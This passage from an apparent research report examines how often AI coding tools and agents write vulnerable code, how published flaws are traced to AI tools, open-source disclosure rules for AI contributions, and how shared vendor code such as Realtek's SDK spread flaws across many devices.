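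Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, has repeated the same test since 2025. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes 80 functions in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, and Veracode's own scanner checks them for four types of flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in the first round. The rate was 83% for SQL injection and 87% for the choice of encryption method. It was 15% for cross-site scripting, in which a web page passes on a script from an attacker, and 12% for log injection, in which an outsider forges entries in a program's log.

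None of Veracode's tasks uses C or C++, and none tests for memory-safety flaws, command injection or hard-coded credentials. The cross-site scripting result is relevant to the settings pages of routers and cameras, but the 56% figure is otherwise of little use for judging firmware.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, provide the best evidence on recent agents. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, they removed code from the affected project and asked an agent to write a replacement. Each task had three versions, covering a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

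The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack for 25.1% of tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol did so for 24.7%. Across all six agents, this success rate was 30.0% for C and 19.4% for C++, although the C++ tasks covered only six vulnerabilities.

The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts passed both sets of tests. They avoided command injection about a third of the time. When the task required withholding certain data from certain users, they succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. Wu and colleagues say the results differ because a length check is part of writing careful code, whereas a rule about who may see which data has to come from outside the code. This fits Chen and colleagues' firmware tests, in which models left out protections that nobody had requested.

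The benchmark is a reasonable guide to the programs on a Linux router, since it uses real projects with a median of 70,000 lines and its C tasks mostly concern memory safety. It is a poorer guide to drivers and to firmware for small microcontrollers. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tasks and was one of the six tested. It ranked in the middle, so it probably gained little from having helped write them.

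### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Languages | How the researchers detected flaws | Share with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahid and colleagues | C and C++ | CodeQL | 5–35% of files |
| Flood | 27 languages | IOActive's own detectors | 32% of programs |
| Veracode | Java, JavaScript, C#, Python | Veracode's own scanner | 44% of tasks |
| Wu and colleagues | Seven, including C and C++ | Attacks on the running program | 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions |

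The choice of tasks probably affects the results most. Sandoval and colleagues mention an early test in which Copilot solved general programming exercises and a scanner found certain flaws in about 2% of its answers. Pearce and colleagues' figure for the same tool was 40%. Different scanners and languages explain some of the gap, but a larger reason is that a typical exercise offers few opportunities to write a vulnerability. Wu and colleagues' tasks were the least like these exercises. Most came from a public collection of vulnerabilities, and the researchers favoured those with the largest fixes in the largest projects.

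Real firmware mixes code that can hardly contain a vulnerability that matters, such as code that blinks a light, with code that has several places for one, such as a message parser. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a rate of 30% or 70% from one of these tests to everything an AI tool writes for a router.

Scanners add errors of their own. If a share p of programs is truly vulnerable, and a scanner flags a share d of the vulnerable programs and a share a of the safe ones, it reports

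p × d + (1 − p) × a.

Suppose that 10% of programs are vulnerable, and that a scanner flags 70% of those but also 10% of the safe ones. It then flags 16% of all programs, 7% correctly and 9% wrongly, so more than half of its warnings are false alarms. With the same detection rate and no false alarms, it would flag 7%.

Such errors occur in practice. In tests by Shahid and colleagues, CodeQL flagged 34% of the files that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote, while another scanner, Snyk Code, flagged none. Sandoval and colleagues tried CodeQL and rejected it because it raised too many false alarms and missed too many real flaws. Instead, three of them spent 66 person-hours reading the programs together, without knowing which group had written each one. Wu and colleagues avoid most false alarms by failing a program only if an attack works. However, they test each program for one known vulnerability, so code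 that passes could still contain others.

Instructions about security can change the results considerably, as they did in Chen and colleagues' firmware tests. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code without vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained 16 and 17 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. When Flood tried a similar reminder on nine models, the two Claude models improved, and the other seven, most of them older or smaller, got slightly worse. A firmware company that uses a strong model should include such a sentence, although more than half of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts still failed with it.

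The software around a model also affects its results. In Flood's test, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when it answered the prompt directly and 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app. Extra security instructions raised this to 83.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 55.9% to 63.4% inside Claude Code.

Wu and colleagues' agents used the same two kinds of software and could build and run their programs, yet most of their code was vulnerable. In one task, for example, Kimi-K3 had to write a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own, none of which used a malicious file, and found and fixed a bug in how it handled damaged archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploaded data with a function that is unsafe for untrusted files.

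For most of the models, secure solutions took about as many steps as vulnerable ones, so letting an agent work longer is unlikely to help by itself. Adding a second model might help, because for 44% of the tasks at least one of the six agents wrote working, secure code, while the best single agent did so for 25%. Wu and colleagues suggest having one model review another's code, but they did not test this.

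### Comparison with human developers

Shahid and colleagues, Flood, Veracode, and Wu and colleagues all measured how often AI-written code contains serious flaws, but not how often human engineers would have made such mistakes in the same code. Their results therefore don't show whether AI tools make devices safer or more dangerous. For example, a tool that puts a serious flaw in 30% of the parsers it writes makes devices more dangerous if engineers would have done so in 20% of the same parsers, but safer if they would have done so in 40%.

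Studies by Perry and colleagues and by Sandoval and colleagues compared people who used an AI assistant with people who worked without one. Their results suggest that assistants in 2022 made some security decisions worse and had little effect on the rate of critical flaws in C. Neither study compared an engineer with an agent that writes a whole program. Most of the participants were students, and an experienced firmware engineer might have made fewer mistakes alone or rejected bad suggestions more quickly.

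The assisted group in Sandoval and colleagues' study also wrote more code, an average of 281 lines compared with 248 in the other group. If its rate of critical flaws per line had been at the limit of 10% above the other group's, its programs would have contained about 25% more critical flaws (1.10 × 281/248 ≈ 1.25). This is an upper estimate for one small experiment, because some of the extra code completed more of the assignment and the difference in length was not statistically significant. The effect could be larger for products, because a company that can produce code cheaply may add features it would otherwise have left out.

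Every task in Wu and colleagues' benchmark comes from a project whose developers had made the mistake that the hidden test checks for, so their original code would have scored zero. The benchmark leaves out the great deal of safe code that the same developers wrote. The 25% result therefore does not show whether agents write better or worse code than people.

A fair comparison would give engineers and agents the same specifications and deadlines, then run the same attacks on both sets of programs. The result would depend heavily on which engineers were chosen. A tool could write worse code than the security team at a large router brand but better code than a hurried contractor at a company that makes cheap white-label cameras. The average effect on home devices would depend on which kind of company relied on the tool most.

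### Whether newer models write safer code

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of Pearce and colleagues' experiment with a later version of Copilot. The share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*.

Veracode argues that progress has since stopped. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reports that the company has tested more than 100 models in four rounds, and the average score has barely moved. But the average can stay flat because most models pass nearly all the tasks on SQL injection and encryption and still fail the other two types. A model that always passed the first two types and always failed the others would score exactly 50%, and six of the eleven models that Veracode added in the summer of 2026 scored between 50% and 53%.

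OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored above this range in 2025, at 70% to 72%. GPT-5.5 led the summer 2026 round with 68%, so the top score rose clearly in 2025 but had not improved further by then. Differences of a few points deserve little weight, though. Veracode's averages of 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for coding models are hard to reconcile with its figure of 56% for all models together.

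Flood's results are less favourable to newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.2% and GPT-5.4, released years later, scored 59.5%. StarCoder2, a small open model, beat both with 62.8%. This may be because the detectors look for risky patterns in the source code, and the short, incomplete programs that a weak model writes contain fewer of them. GPT-5.4 also scored much higher inside the Codex app, which suggests that the plain model could write safer code than it usually did.

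Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that two of the more capable models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, sometimes reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. A firmware engineer who asks a model for a common network service could likewise get an old, flawed version.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports experiments in which models' ability to find vulnerabilities was largely separate from their ability to avoid writing them. A company could still have a model search new code for flaws before release, but it would have to make this a separate step.

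The same paper examines how insecure code already in a project affects what agents add to it. The agents Wu and colleagues tested were at least as likely to write secure code when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in one missing function. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose to nearly a third on the largest tasks. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a small gap tends to follow the structure around it, which in these projects had led the original developers to make a security mistake. This matters for firmware because few teams start from nothing, and most work on an existing router or camera consists of such small additions, often to an SDK that the chip maker wrote many years ago.

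## Published vulnerabilities traced to AI coding tools

Laboratory tests measure how often AI tools write vulnerable code, but not how many of the flaws reach software that people use. Since May 2025, the Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) at the Georgia Institute of Technology has tried to count them. For its public tracker, the Vibe Security Radar, the lab searches published vulnerabilities for those that an AI coding tool introduced. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person has an AI tool write software and hardly reads the result.

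### How the Radar traces a flaw

The method depends on Git, the system in which most software projects store their code. Git saves each change as a commit, which records the lines that changed, who changed them and when, and a short message from the author.

According to its methods page, Vibe Security Radar starts by collecting advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities, from GitHub's database, the US National Vulnerability Database and similar sources. Most advisories carry a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalogue. For each advisory, the program looks for the commit that fixed the flaw by following the advisory's links or, if those don't lead to it, searching GitHub for the vulnerability's number.

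The program then works backwards from the fix, using Git's "blame" command to find the commit that last wrote the lines the fix changed. This works well when a fix replaces a faulty line, but tracing is harder when a fix only adds something, like the missing length check in the sensor example, because no old line has changed. A tracing program then has to choose a nearby line, such as the copy itself, which a different person or tool may have written.

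The program then searches commits for marks left by AI tools. Depending on the tool, the mark may be a co-author credit, a recognisable email address or a phrase in the commit message. The program recognises marks from 40 tools, which are listed on the methods page.

Finally, an AI model reads the fix to identify the flaw and judges whether the marked commit caused it. Without this step, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* would count commits that only touched the same file. According to the methods page, the model is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, but entries from March 2026 carry verdicts from the more capable GPT-5.4. The notes accompanying the Radar's code put the precision of a first screening at about 80%, so roughly one in five of the cases that pass it are false alarms, which a longer investigation by an AI agent has to remove.

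### What the counts show

By 20 March 2026 the Radar had confirmed 74 cases. About 18 dated from 2025, 6 from January 2026, 15 from February and 35 from the first 20 days of March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high risk, and mentions command injection among them. The dashboard that Georgia Tech SSLab published a few days later lists 78 cases up to 24 March. These counts predate the current generation of coding agents.

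The steep rise does not show that the tools were getting worse, because developers were also using them far more. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* cites an estimate that Claude Code had added over 30 billion lines to public projects in 90 days. Cases are also dated by when the flaw was published, which can be a year or more after a tool wrote the code. About 20 of the 74 cases came from a single project, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers.

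The true number of cases is almost certainly higher. The Radar can attribute a flaw only if the commit carries a mark, and many commits written with AI carry none. Developers can also delete the marks. Some flaws never get a public advisory, and of the 46,831 advisories on the later dashboard, only 24% came with a fix, so the program had nothing to trace for about 35,600 of them.

The tools also cannot be ranked by their number of cases, because not all AI-written code carries a mark of the tool that wrote it. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March and GitHub Copilot for four. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, said that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while the suggestions Copilot makes as a developer types leave no trace. A fair ranking would also have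 to divide each tool's cases by the amount of code it wrote.

Hanqing Zhao estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. The estimate rests largely on OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and whose developers relied heavily on AI. The Radar could confirm only around 20 of these cases because the developers had removed most of the marks. If AI wrote the faulty code behind all 300, the multiplier for OpenClaw would be 15, so a multiplier of five to ten fits OpenClaw only if AI was responsible for between a third and two-thirds of them. That is plausible, but a project that keeps its marks would need a much smaller multiplier, and one whose developers mainly use autocomplete might need a larger one. The estimate is an informed guess, and it does not cover closed-source firmware.

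Hanqing Zhao told The Register that the low number of cases "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality." Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub at the time, whereas the 74 cases made up only 0.17% of the 43,849 advisories that the Radar had analysed.

Blind spots probably explain much of the gap, but the comparison is also uneven. Among advisories with a known fix, the AI-linked share was about 0.7%. Many flaws published in early 2026 were also in code written before coding agents existed, so even a perfect detector could have found a share below 4%. The Radar's figures therefore can't show whether AI-written code is more or less safe than human-written code.

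Some of the confirmed cases may be wrong as well. A mark on a commit shows that an AI tool took part, but a person may have written the faulty line. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for traces of AI in the commits that repair published vulnerabilities, and treats them as candidates rather than proof that a machine wrote the code. The Radar goes further by having a model investigate each case, but its dashboard still warns of possible errors and omissions.

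### Why firmware rarely appears

Suppose an AI tool writes a command injection flaw into a router's settings page, and a researcher reports it. The brand fixes its private code, releases a new image and publishes an advisory telling owners to install version 2.1. The Radar can collect the advisory but cannot find the commit that fixed the flaw, so it cannot trace the flaw to the AI tool. The brand's records might show that Claude Code wrote the page, but nobody outside the company can read them.

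Published source code does not always help trace a vulnerability to an AI tool. The Linux kernel's licence requires a router maker that uses the kernel to offer customers its source code, but the maker can supply a single archive without the history of who wrote what. That history is also missing when a company copies a chip maker's SDK into a new project in one large commit, because Git then attributes every line to the employee who copied it. Vulnerabilities in products past their support period are even harder to trace, because the makers often write no fix to trace back from.

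Researchers at Georgia Tech are working on models that recognise unmarked AI-written code by its variable names, function structure and error handling. This could reveal many more cases in open-source projects. The models would probably help less with firmware images, because compiling usually discards variable names and rearranges functions.

### A flaw in an encryption library for microcontrollers

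The ten newest entries on the March dashboard are mostly about web applications and OpenClaw. One is a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to the chat service of Synology, which makes network storage devices. Only one entry concerns code written for devices, a flaw in the wolfSSL encryption library for embedded systems. It affects microcontrollers with Arm's Cortex-M processors, which are used in the nRF52840 and many other small chips.

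The flaw involves ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two devices agree on a secret key. To create keys, a device expands short random values, called seeds, into much longer sequences of numbers. An attacker with physical access to the device can disturb the chip during this step, for example by briefly changing its voltage, so that the program uses a corrupted seed or reads the seed from the wrong address. This can expose the keys. OSV's *CVE-2026-3503* gives the flaw a medium severity score of 4.3 out of 10. The attack is difficult and requires physical access, so nobody can use it to take over devices across the internet.

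Vibe Security Radar's *CVE-2026-3503* (2026) traces the ML-KEM part to Devin, an AI agent that writes code largely on its own. In March 2025 Devin created a source file while updating the library from Kyber, the algorithm's earlier name, to ML-KEM. The code stored two seeds side by side in one block of memory. The later fix moved the secret seed to separate storage and added a check that the copy was intact. GPT-5.4 confirmed Devin's role with a stated confidence of 95%.

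However, wolfSSL's human developers had already used the same design in the Kyber code. The Radar counts the case because Devin wrote the new file, which is reasonable if the aim is to record where vulnerable code came from. The case is weak evidence that AI made the library less secure, because an engineer doing the same update might well have kept the design too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* warns that each existing vulnerability can become a template for new ones. The wolfSSL flaw is also a missing protection against tampering, similar to those that models left out in Chen and colleagues' firmware tests.

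The public record lists wolfSSL's source code as affected but does not name a device. To confirm a case in a shipped product, someone would have to show that an AI tool wrote the faulty lines, that the product's firmware includes them, and that an attacker can exploit them there. The Radar's investigation covers the first point. The second depends on each manufacturer, which can leave out algorithms it does not need when it builds wolfSSL into its firmware.

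The wolfSSL case therefore links an AI tool to a flaw in a component for devices, but not to a flaw in any particular product on sale. The lack of a link to a product is not evidence that such flaws are rare in products, because the Radar can examine so little firmware. Manufacturers are much better placed to look for them because they have the full history of their own code, but they have little reason to publish what they find.

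### Rules for AI contributions to open-source firmware

Outsiders can track AI use more easily in the open-source parts of firmware, provided that contributors disclose it. The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag was meant to make disclosure routine, but kernel developers soon disagreed about it. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put forward a proposal by the kernel developer Christian Brauner to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner objected that naming a model gave its maker free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer, a developer who decides which changes to accept, was deleting the tags.

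Another proposal that month would have removed the tag, on the grounds that the data was flawed and had no clear purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, opposed the proposal because he wanted to know when a contributor had used a language model so he could review the patch accordingly.

In October the Linux kernel maintainers decided to drop the AI tag requirement. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported the change as settled. A day later, *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (Linuxiac, 2026) described it as a proposal. By November, *AI Coding Assistants* in the kernel documentation no longer called for the tag. It still requires a person to review all AI-generated code, sign the contribution and take full responsibility for it, and it forbids AI agents from signing.

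Maintainers still want to hear about AI use, but they suggested that contributors mention it in the cover letter instead of the changelog, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision. The changelog is the message Git stores permanently with each commit. A cover letter is an email that introduces a set of patches, and it usually stays in the mailing-list archive.

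This makes future flaws harder to trace. A program like the Radar reads commits, so it will miss an AI-assisted change that only a cover letter discloses. LPAR's blogger complains that nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI introduced a defect. The criticism is fair, although a researcher could still match commits to the public email archives. By contrast, the Linux kernel documentation's earlier guidance, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, in June 2026 gave a function written by a chatbot as an example of something to record in the changelog.

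AI-assisted kernel code can also reach devices before their makers move to a new kernel version. Developers regularly copy fixes from the newest kernel into older supported versions, such as 5.10, which some routers use. If an AI tool helped write such a fix, a router can receive the code in an ordinary security update.

In July 2026, the rules for Zephyr, the operating system in the sensor example, closely followed the kernel's earlier rules. Under the Zephyr Project's *Contribution Guidelines*, human contributors were responsible for reviewing AI-generated code and were asked to add an "Assisted-by" tag. If Zephyr keeps the tag, researchers will be able to trace flaws in Zephyr to AI tools more easily than flaws in new kernel code.

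OpenWrt, a Linux-based operating system for routers, had no policy on AI coding assistants in April 2026, according to *Policy for AI Coding Assistants* (Mehrtens, 2026). Mehrtens, an OpenWrt developer, had started using AI tools and was "pretty sure" that other contributors had too. Mehrtens always disclosed AI use in the commit message, but no rule required others to. The proposed rules would allow AI tools, require contributors to understand the code they submit, and ask them to disclose any use of AI.

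Trusted Firmware, a group of projects that provide security software for Arm chips, also accepts AI-assisted code. Its *Guidance on AI-assisted contributions* asks contributors to check that the AI tool's terms of use do not conflict with the project's licence.

These rules apply only to code submitted to the projects. A router maker that adds an AI-written settings page to its OpenWrt-based firmware does not have to follow OpenWrt's contribution rules for that page or disclose how it was written.

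## One flaw shared by many products

Manufacturers passed vulnerabilities to one another long before AI tools wrote firmware. When many products use code from the same source, an error in that code becomes a shared flaw, the same vulnerability in all of them. People wrote the faulty code in both cases below, a chip maker's SDK and a white-label camera. An AI model that many companies use might spread errors in a similar way, without anyone copying a file.

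### Realtek's SDK

Realtek makes Wi-Fi chips for inexpensive routers and many other devices. In 2021 Quentin Kaiser, a researcher at the firmware security company ONEKEY, was studying a cable modem and found that its Wi-Fi ran on a separate Realtek chip with its own cut-down Linux. Several programs on that chip accepted messages from the network, and all of them came from Realtek's software development kit (SDK). Kaiser's *Advisory* reports more than a dozen vulnerabilities in these programs, including memory-safety flaws and command injection, that let an attacker without a password take full control of a device.

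One error closely resembles the unchecked copy in the sensor example. A parser for UPnP, a protocol that devices on a home network use to find each other, sets aside 10 bytes for a port number and then copies in however many characters the sender supplied. Another program, apparently a diagnostic tool, passes text from the network to a command interpreter. Realtek tried to fix that flaw after a 2015 report, but the fix did not work.

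To find the affected products, Kaiser searched for the vulnerable UPnP software on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The search returned 198 different product descriptions from at least 65 vendors, among them ASUS, Belkin, D-Link, Netgear and Zyxel. Most were routers and Wi-Fi repeaters, but the SDK also turned up in cameras and connected toys. Kaiser assumed that each product had sold 5,000 units on average, which gives 990,000 devices. The 5,000 is a guess; an average of 1,000 would give about 200,000 devices, and 20,000 would give nearly four million.

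The number of products is more reliable, though probably too low. Shodan detects only devices that answer UPnP requests from the internet, which a properly configured router does not do. Some descriptions on the list are generic Realtek names, presumably because a maker never changed the default, so one entry may cover several products. But a product can also contain a faulty program without being open to attack through it. Some devices start the diagnostic tool automatically, some start it only when another program calls it, and some never run it.

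Realtek reacted quickly. It received Kaiser's report on 18 May 2021 and had patched code by 10 June, although Kaiser found that some of the new checks could still be bypassed. The fix available to device makers depended on which version of the SDK they had used. Realtek released a corrected version of the newest, called Luna, and supplied patches for the older Jungle SDK that makers had to merge into their own copies. The oldest branch was eleven years old and no longer supported, so products built on it received no fix. Realtek published its advisory on 13 August and Kaiser published the details three days later. Unless Realtek had warned them privately, device makers had three days to merge the patches, test new images and get them to owners before the details were public.

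Other researchers had already found problems in individual products without realising that the code was Realtek's. The brands they told fixed their own copies but did not notify Realtek, which left other brands' products vulnerable.

Cisco Talos (2024), the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, found 15 further vulnerabilities in the Jungle SDK while examining a LevelOne router. Realtek patched the SDK, but LevelOne declined to release a fix for the router.

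Attackers are still trying to exploit the 2021 flaws. By December 2022, researchers at Palo Alto Networks had seen 134 million attempts to exploit the flaw in the diagnostic tool, according to SC Media. That figure is for attempts, not hijacked devices, and automated attacks try the same addresses repeatedly. The Hacker News' *Realtek Jungle SDK Exploit Attempts Deliver Cling Botnet With STUN-Based C2* (2026) reports that the security company Nozomi Networks saw a new spike in attempts from about 5 September 2026, five years after the patch. Some of those attempts delivered Cling, malware that adds devices to a botnet (a group of hijacked devices controlled together).

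Cling also carries attack code for seven other flaws in routers and video recorders. One is a Realtek SDK flaw from 2014, which Realtek responded to by replacing the faulty UPnP program. The memory-safety flaws Kaiser described were in the replacements.

A shared chip is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than shared software is. G DATA (2026), a German security company, describes attacks on old Linksys and D-Link routers and QNAP storage devices that all contain chips from one Realtek family. The attackers used three vulnerabilities with catalogue numbers from 2013, 2016 and 2025, none of which Kaiser reported. Manufacturers installed these chips mostly between 2012 and 2015, so the chip may indicate little more than the devices' age.

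### A 2002 flaw in a camera sold in 2026

The Wansview Q5 is a cheap indoor camera that people buy to watch a baby or a pet. The firmware security company Finite State found that it contained a small, free web server with a vulnerability that had been public since 2002 (Pesce, 2026, *A 20-Year-Old IoT Vulnerability Is Still Shipping in a 2026 Home Camera*).

The server was meant only to provide saved images from one folder, but it never checked that a requested file was in that folder, and it had permission to read every file on the camera. Without a password, anyone on the same network could therefore read the administrator's login and a token that opens the owner's cloud account and its live video. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-56718* reports that the Wi-Fi password was exposed too.

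Finite State found two more flaws that let an outsider crash the camera. It did not turn them into a full takeover, but CyberInsider reports that the firmware lacked three standard protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. A compiler and operating system can usually provide these without changes to the program's code.

Wansview handled the report well. Finite State began the disclosure in January 2026, and in April Wansview sent out an automatic update that removed the web server and rebuilt the image feature without it. Any Q5 that is online should have the new version by now.

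The Wansview Q5 is a white-label device from AjCloud, a Chinese company that supplies several brands with cameras, firmware, phone apps and the cloud service that connects them. Finite State confirmed the fix only on the Wansview camera and advises treating other products on the same base as vulnerable until someone shows otherwise. The CVE entry lists AjCloud's firmware and not Wansview, so an owner who searched for the name on the box could easily miss it. The version it gives as fixed is the one Wansview's customers received, and it is unclear whether the other brands have passed that version on.

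The claim that the web server reached other brands is a well-supported inference from how AjCloud works. In *Storm on the Horizon*, a study of the Q5 for the software company Elastic, Mager and Forte found that the brands' apps were identical apart from the logos. They also found a flaw in AjCloud's cloud service that gave outsiders access to cameras. All the models they tested, which came from several vendors, were vulnerable to it. They cite an estimate by IPVM, a research group that covers surveillance equipment, that at least one million devices are connected to AjCloud's platform. The estimate does not show how many of these are cameras with the old web server.

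Pesce suggests that this well-known flaw went unnoticed for so long because a developer needed a web server, picked one that worked and moved on, and no company in the chain kept a list of the firmware's components. Finite State sells a product that makes such lists, so it has a reason to stress this explanation. The explanation is still convincing, because comparing the server's name with the public catalogue would have revealed the problem.

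### The standard that people have set

Kaiser contacted Realtek a month before GitHub released the first preview of Copilot, and some of the faulty code was more than a decade old by then. People also wrote the camera's web server, long before AI coding tools existed. Tests of AI-written code nevertheless find the same kinds of errors: a missing length check, outside text inserted into a system command, and a program with more access than it needs.

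For a company that makes cheap cameras, the alternative to AI-written code may therefore be a forgotten web server from 2002, or an SDK whose supplier failed to fix a reported flaw, rather than the work of a careful security team. Code from a current AI agent could well be better than either, but it could also be worse than what the company would have copied from a well-maintained project. These two cases don't show which is more likely, because researchers publish the firmware in which they find serious flaws, and the average product is presumably better.

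It is also getting harder to tell which firmware belongs to the human baseline. *Cudy router flaws could allow root command execution* (Mitchell, August 2026) describes two flaws in one hardware version of the Cudy WR3000 router. The firmware uses the same secret key on every unit to recognise authorised clients, and clients that pass this check can reach a command injection flaw. The researchers tested the router's programs in an emulator and did not complete an attack on a physical router. Cudy disputes that its latest version is vulnerable. A hurried engineer or an AI tool could have made either mistake, and the public account does not indicate which.

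### Could an AI model act as a common supplier?

Realtek's flaws spread because dozens of companies built their products on the same files. One argument for expecting something similar from AI is that many device makers use the same few models, and a model tends to respond to similar requests with similar code, including errors. An attacker who finds one of these errors can then look for it in other companies' products.

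The evidence that firmware makers depend on the same few models is indirect. The surveys of embedded developers found wide use of AI tools but did not measure how many companies use each model. Claude Code appears in many public commits on GitHub, but most of these are for other kinds of software. The makers of white-label cameras may use different tools from everyone else.

Some errors recur across models. In IOActive's tests, most models wrote a secret into the source code when given one of the C prompts. For 56% of the tasks in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, none of the six agents produced code that was both working and secure. Whenever two agents' programs worked but did not withstand the attack, both contained a version of the same flaw. Companies could therefore use six different models and still end up with the same weakness.

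Evidence that one model repeats itself is much stronger, and it comes from firmware. When Chen and colleagues had models write the same program several times, the same protections tended to be missing each time. Their scores for one attempt and for the best of five give a measure of this repetition. GPT-5.1 left out 54.2% of the protections in a typical version, and 46.1% were missing from all five. So if a protection was missing from one version, the chance that the other four lacked it too was 46.1 / 54.2, or about 85%. Had each version been independent of the others, the chance would have been 0.542⁴, or about 9%. The same calculation for the other models in the earlier table gives similar results:

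| Model | Missing from one version | Missing from all five | Chance that the other four lack it too | Chance if versions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 46% | 85% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 48% | 89% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 60% | 54% | 90% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | 54% | 95% | 11% |

These versions all came from identical requests, which makes repetition most likely, and a missing protection is not always exploitable. But there was far more repetition than independent versions would produce, so a good deal would probably remain between companies that asked for the same thing in different words.

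Models can also repeat flaws by recalling old code, as two of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested sometimes did. Kaiser found the source code of Realtek's UPnP programs on GitHub through an ordinary web search, and AI companies commonly train coding models on public code. Parts of a flawed SDK could reappear this way in products that never contained a Realtek chip, although no study cited here has observed this.

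A password or key made up by a language model may look random without being so, because the model builds text piece by piece and tends to choose the pieces most likely to come next. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model produces one particular string in 5% of the cases in which a developer asks for a default password. If the developers of 1,000 products accepted the model's first suggestion, about 50 products would have the same password. A hard-coded credential normally endangers one product line, as in the Cudy router, but this one would work on devices from unrelated companies. IOActive's result shows that models readily put secrets into source code, but not how often those secrets are the same. Manufacturers can easily avoid the problem by using a proper random number generator at the factory to create a different password for every unit.

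How easily an attacker could find and exploit the other affected products depends on the type of flaw. Realtek's UPnP software and the camera's web server both send their name and version to anyone who contacts them, which is how Kaiser could count products remotely. AI-written code usually has no such label, but an attacker can check for a repeated password by trying it on each device. Command injection in a typical settings page is harder to exploit across products because the pages differ, though an attacker would know what kind of mistake to look for. Memory-safety flaws are the hardest to exploit across products. Two parsers can lack the same length check but arrange their memory differently, so input that takes over one device may only crash the other.

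Attackers do not depend on shared flaws. Cling's creators collected eight vulnerabilities, most of which affect a single brand or a few models. Repeated AI errors would let attackers collect vulnerabilities with less effort.

### How much the differences between companies help

Companies give the same model different instructions and code to work on. Tests by Pearce and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues showed that both can greatly change how often it writes a flaw. A company with good templates and standing instructions would avoid many of the errors that its competitors ship.

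This helps least where the chip maker's SDK supplies the surrounding code. When engineers at 65 companies ask their tools to add a settings page to the same SDK, the tools start from much the same code, including its insecure coding patterns. Fixing the SDK would then not fix the pages that a model had written by imitating it.

AI companies also replace their models every few months, while device makers have kept building products on the same SDK for a decade. Frequent replacement should limit how many products get code from any one version. But products can still share flaws if new models repeat the old ones' mistakes, and in Veracode's tests of web code, most newer models have kept failing on the same two types of flaw.

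AI-written programs vary more in their text than copies of a library do, but they may still share the same flaws. Realtek's SDK offers two versions of the router settings page, each written for a different web server with different function calls. Kaiser found "the exact same vulnerabilities" in both. An attack on one version may need adjusting to work on the other, but devices running either are vulnerable, and both programs need repair.

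### Who would fix a repeated error?

One organisation can write the fix for a shared library. Realtek released its first patches in a little over three weeks, and every customer could look for the flaws under a single set of CVE numbers. If a model had written similar faulty parsers for 65 companies, a researcher who found the first would have no single supplier to notify about the others. Each company would have to find and patch its own flaw and publish its own advisory, with nothing to link the advisories. Some brands repaired their copies of Realtek's code without telling anyone, and this would be the normal case.

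In cheap devices, having a maintainer who fixes shared code is less of an advantage than it sounds. Realtek no longer supported its oldest SDK. Boa, the open-source web server in the Jungle SDK, is discontinued, according to Cisco Talos. LevelOne chose not to use a patch available from its supplier. A maintainer's fix helps only companies that still look for fixes and apply them, and those companies could probably repair AI-written code as well.

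Unlike Realtek, the company behind a model can improve new code for every customer at once. It can train the next version to add the missing check, and customers have no fix to merge, but firmware already in people's homes stays unchanged.

For existing products, the nearest equivalent to a library patch would be a published rule for static analysis tools, which every manufacturer could run on its own source code. Such a rule can catch a missing length check regardless of how the model named the variables or arranged the code. Hard-coded secrets are also fairly easy to search for, but a missing restriction on who may see which data is much harder to find. Someone still has to run the search, and none of the companies behind the Wansview camera did so for a flaw already listed in a public catalogue.

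## The Mirai and Aisuru botnets

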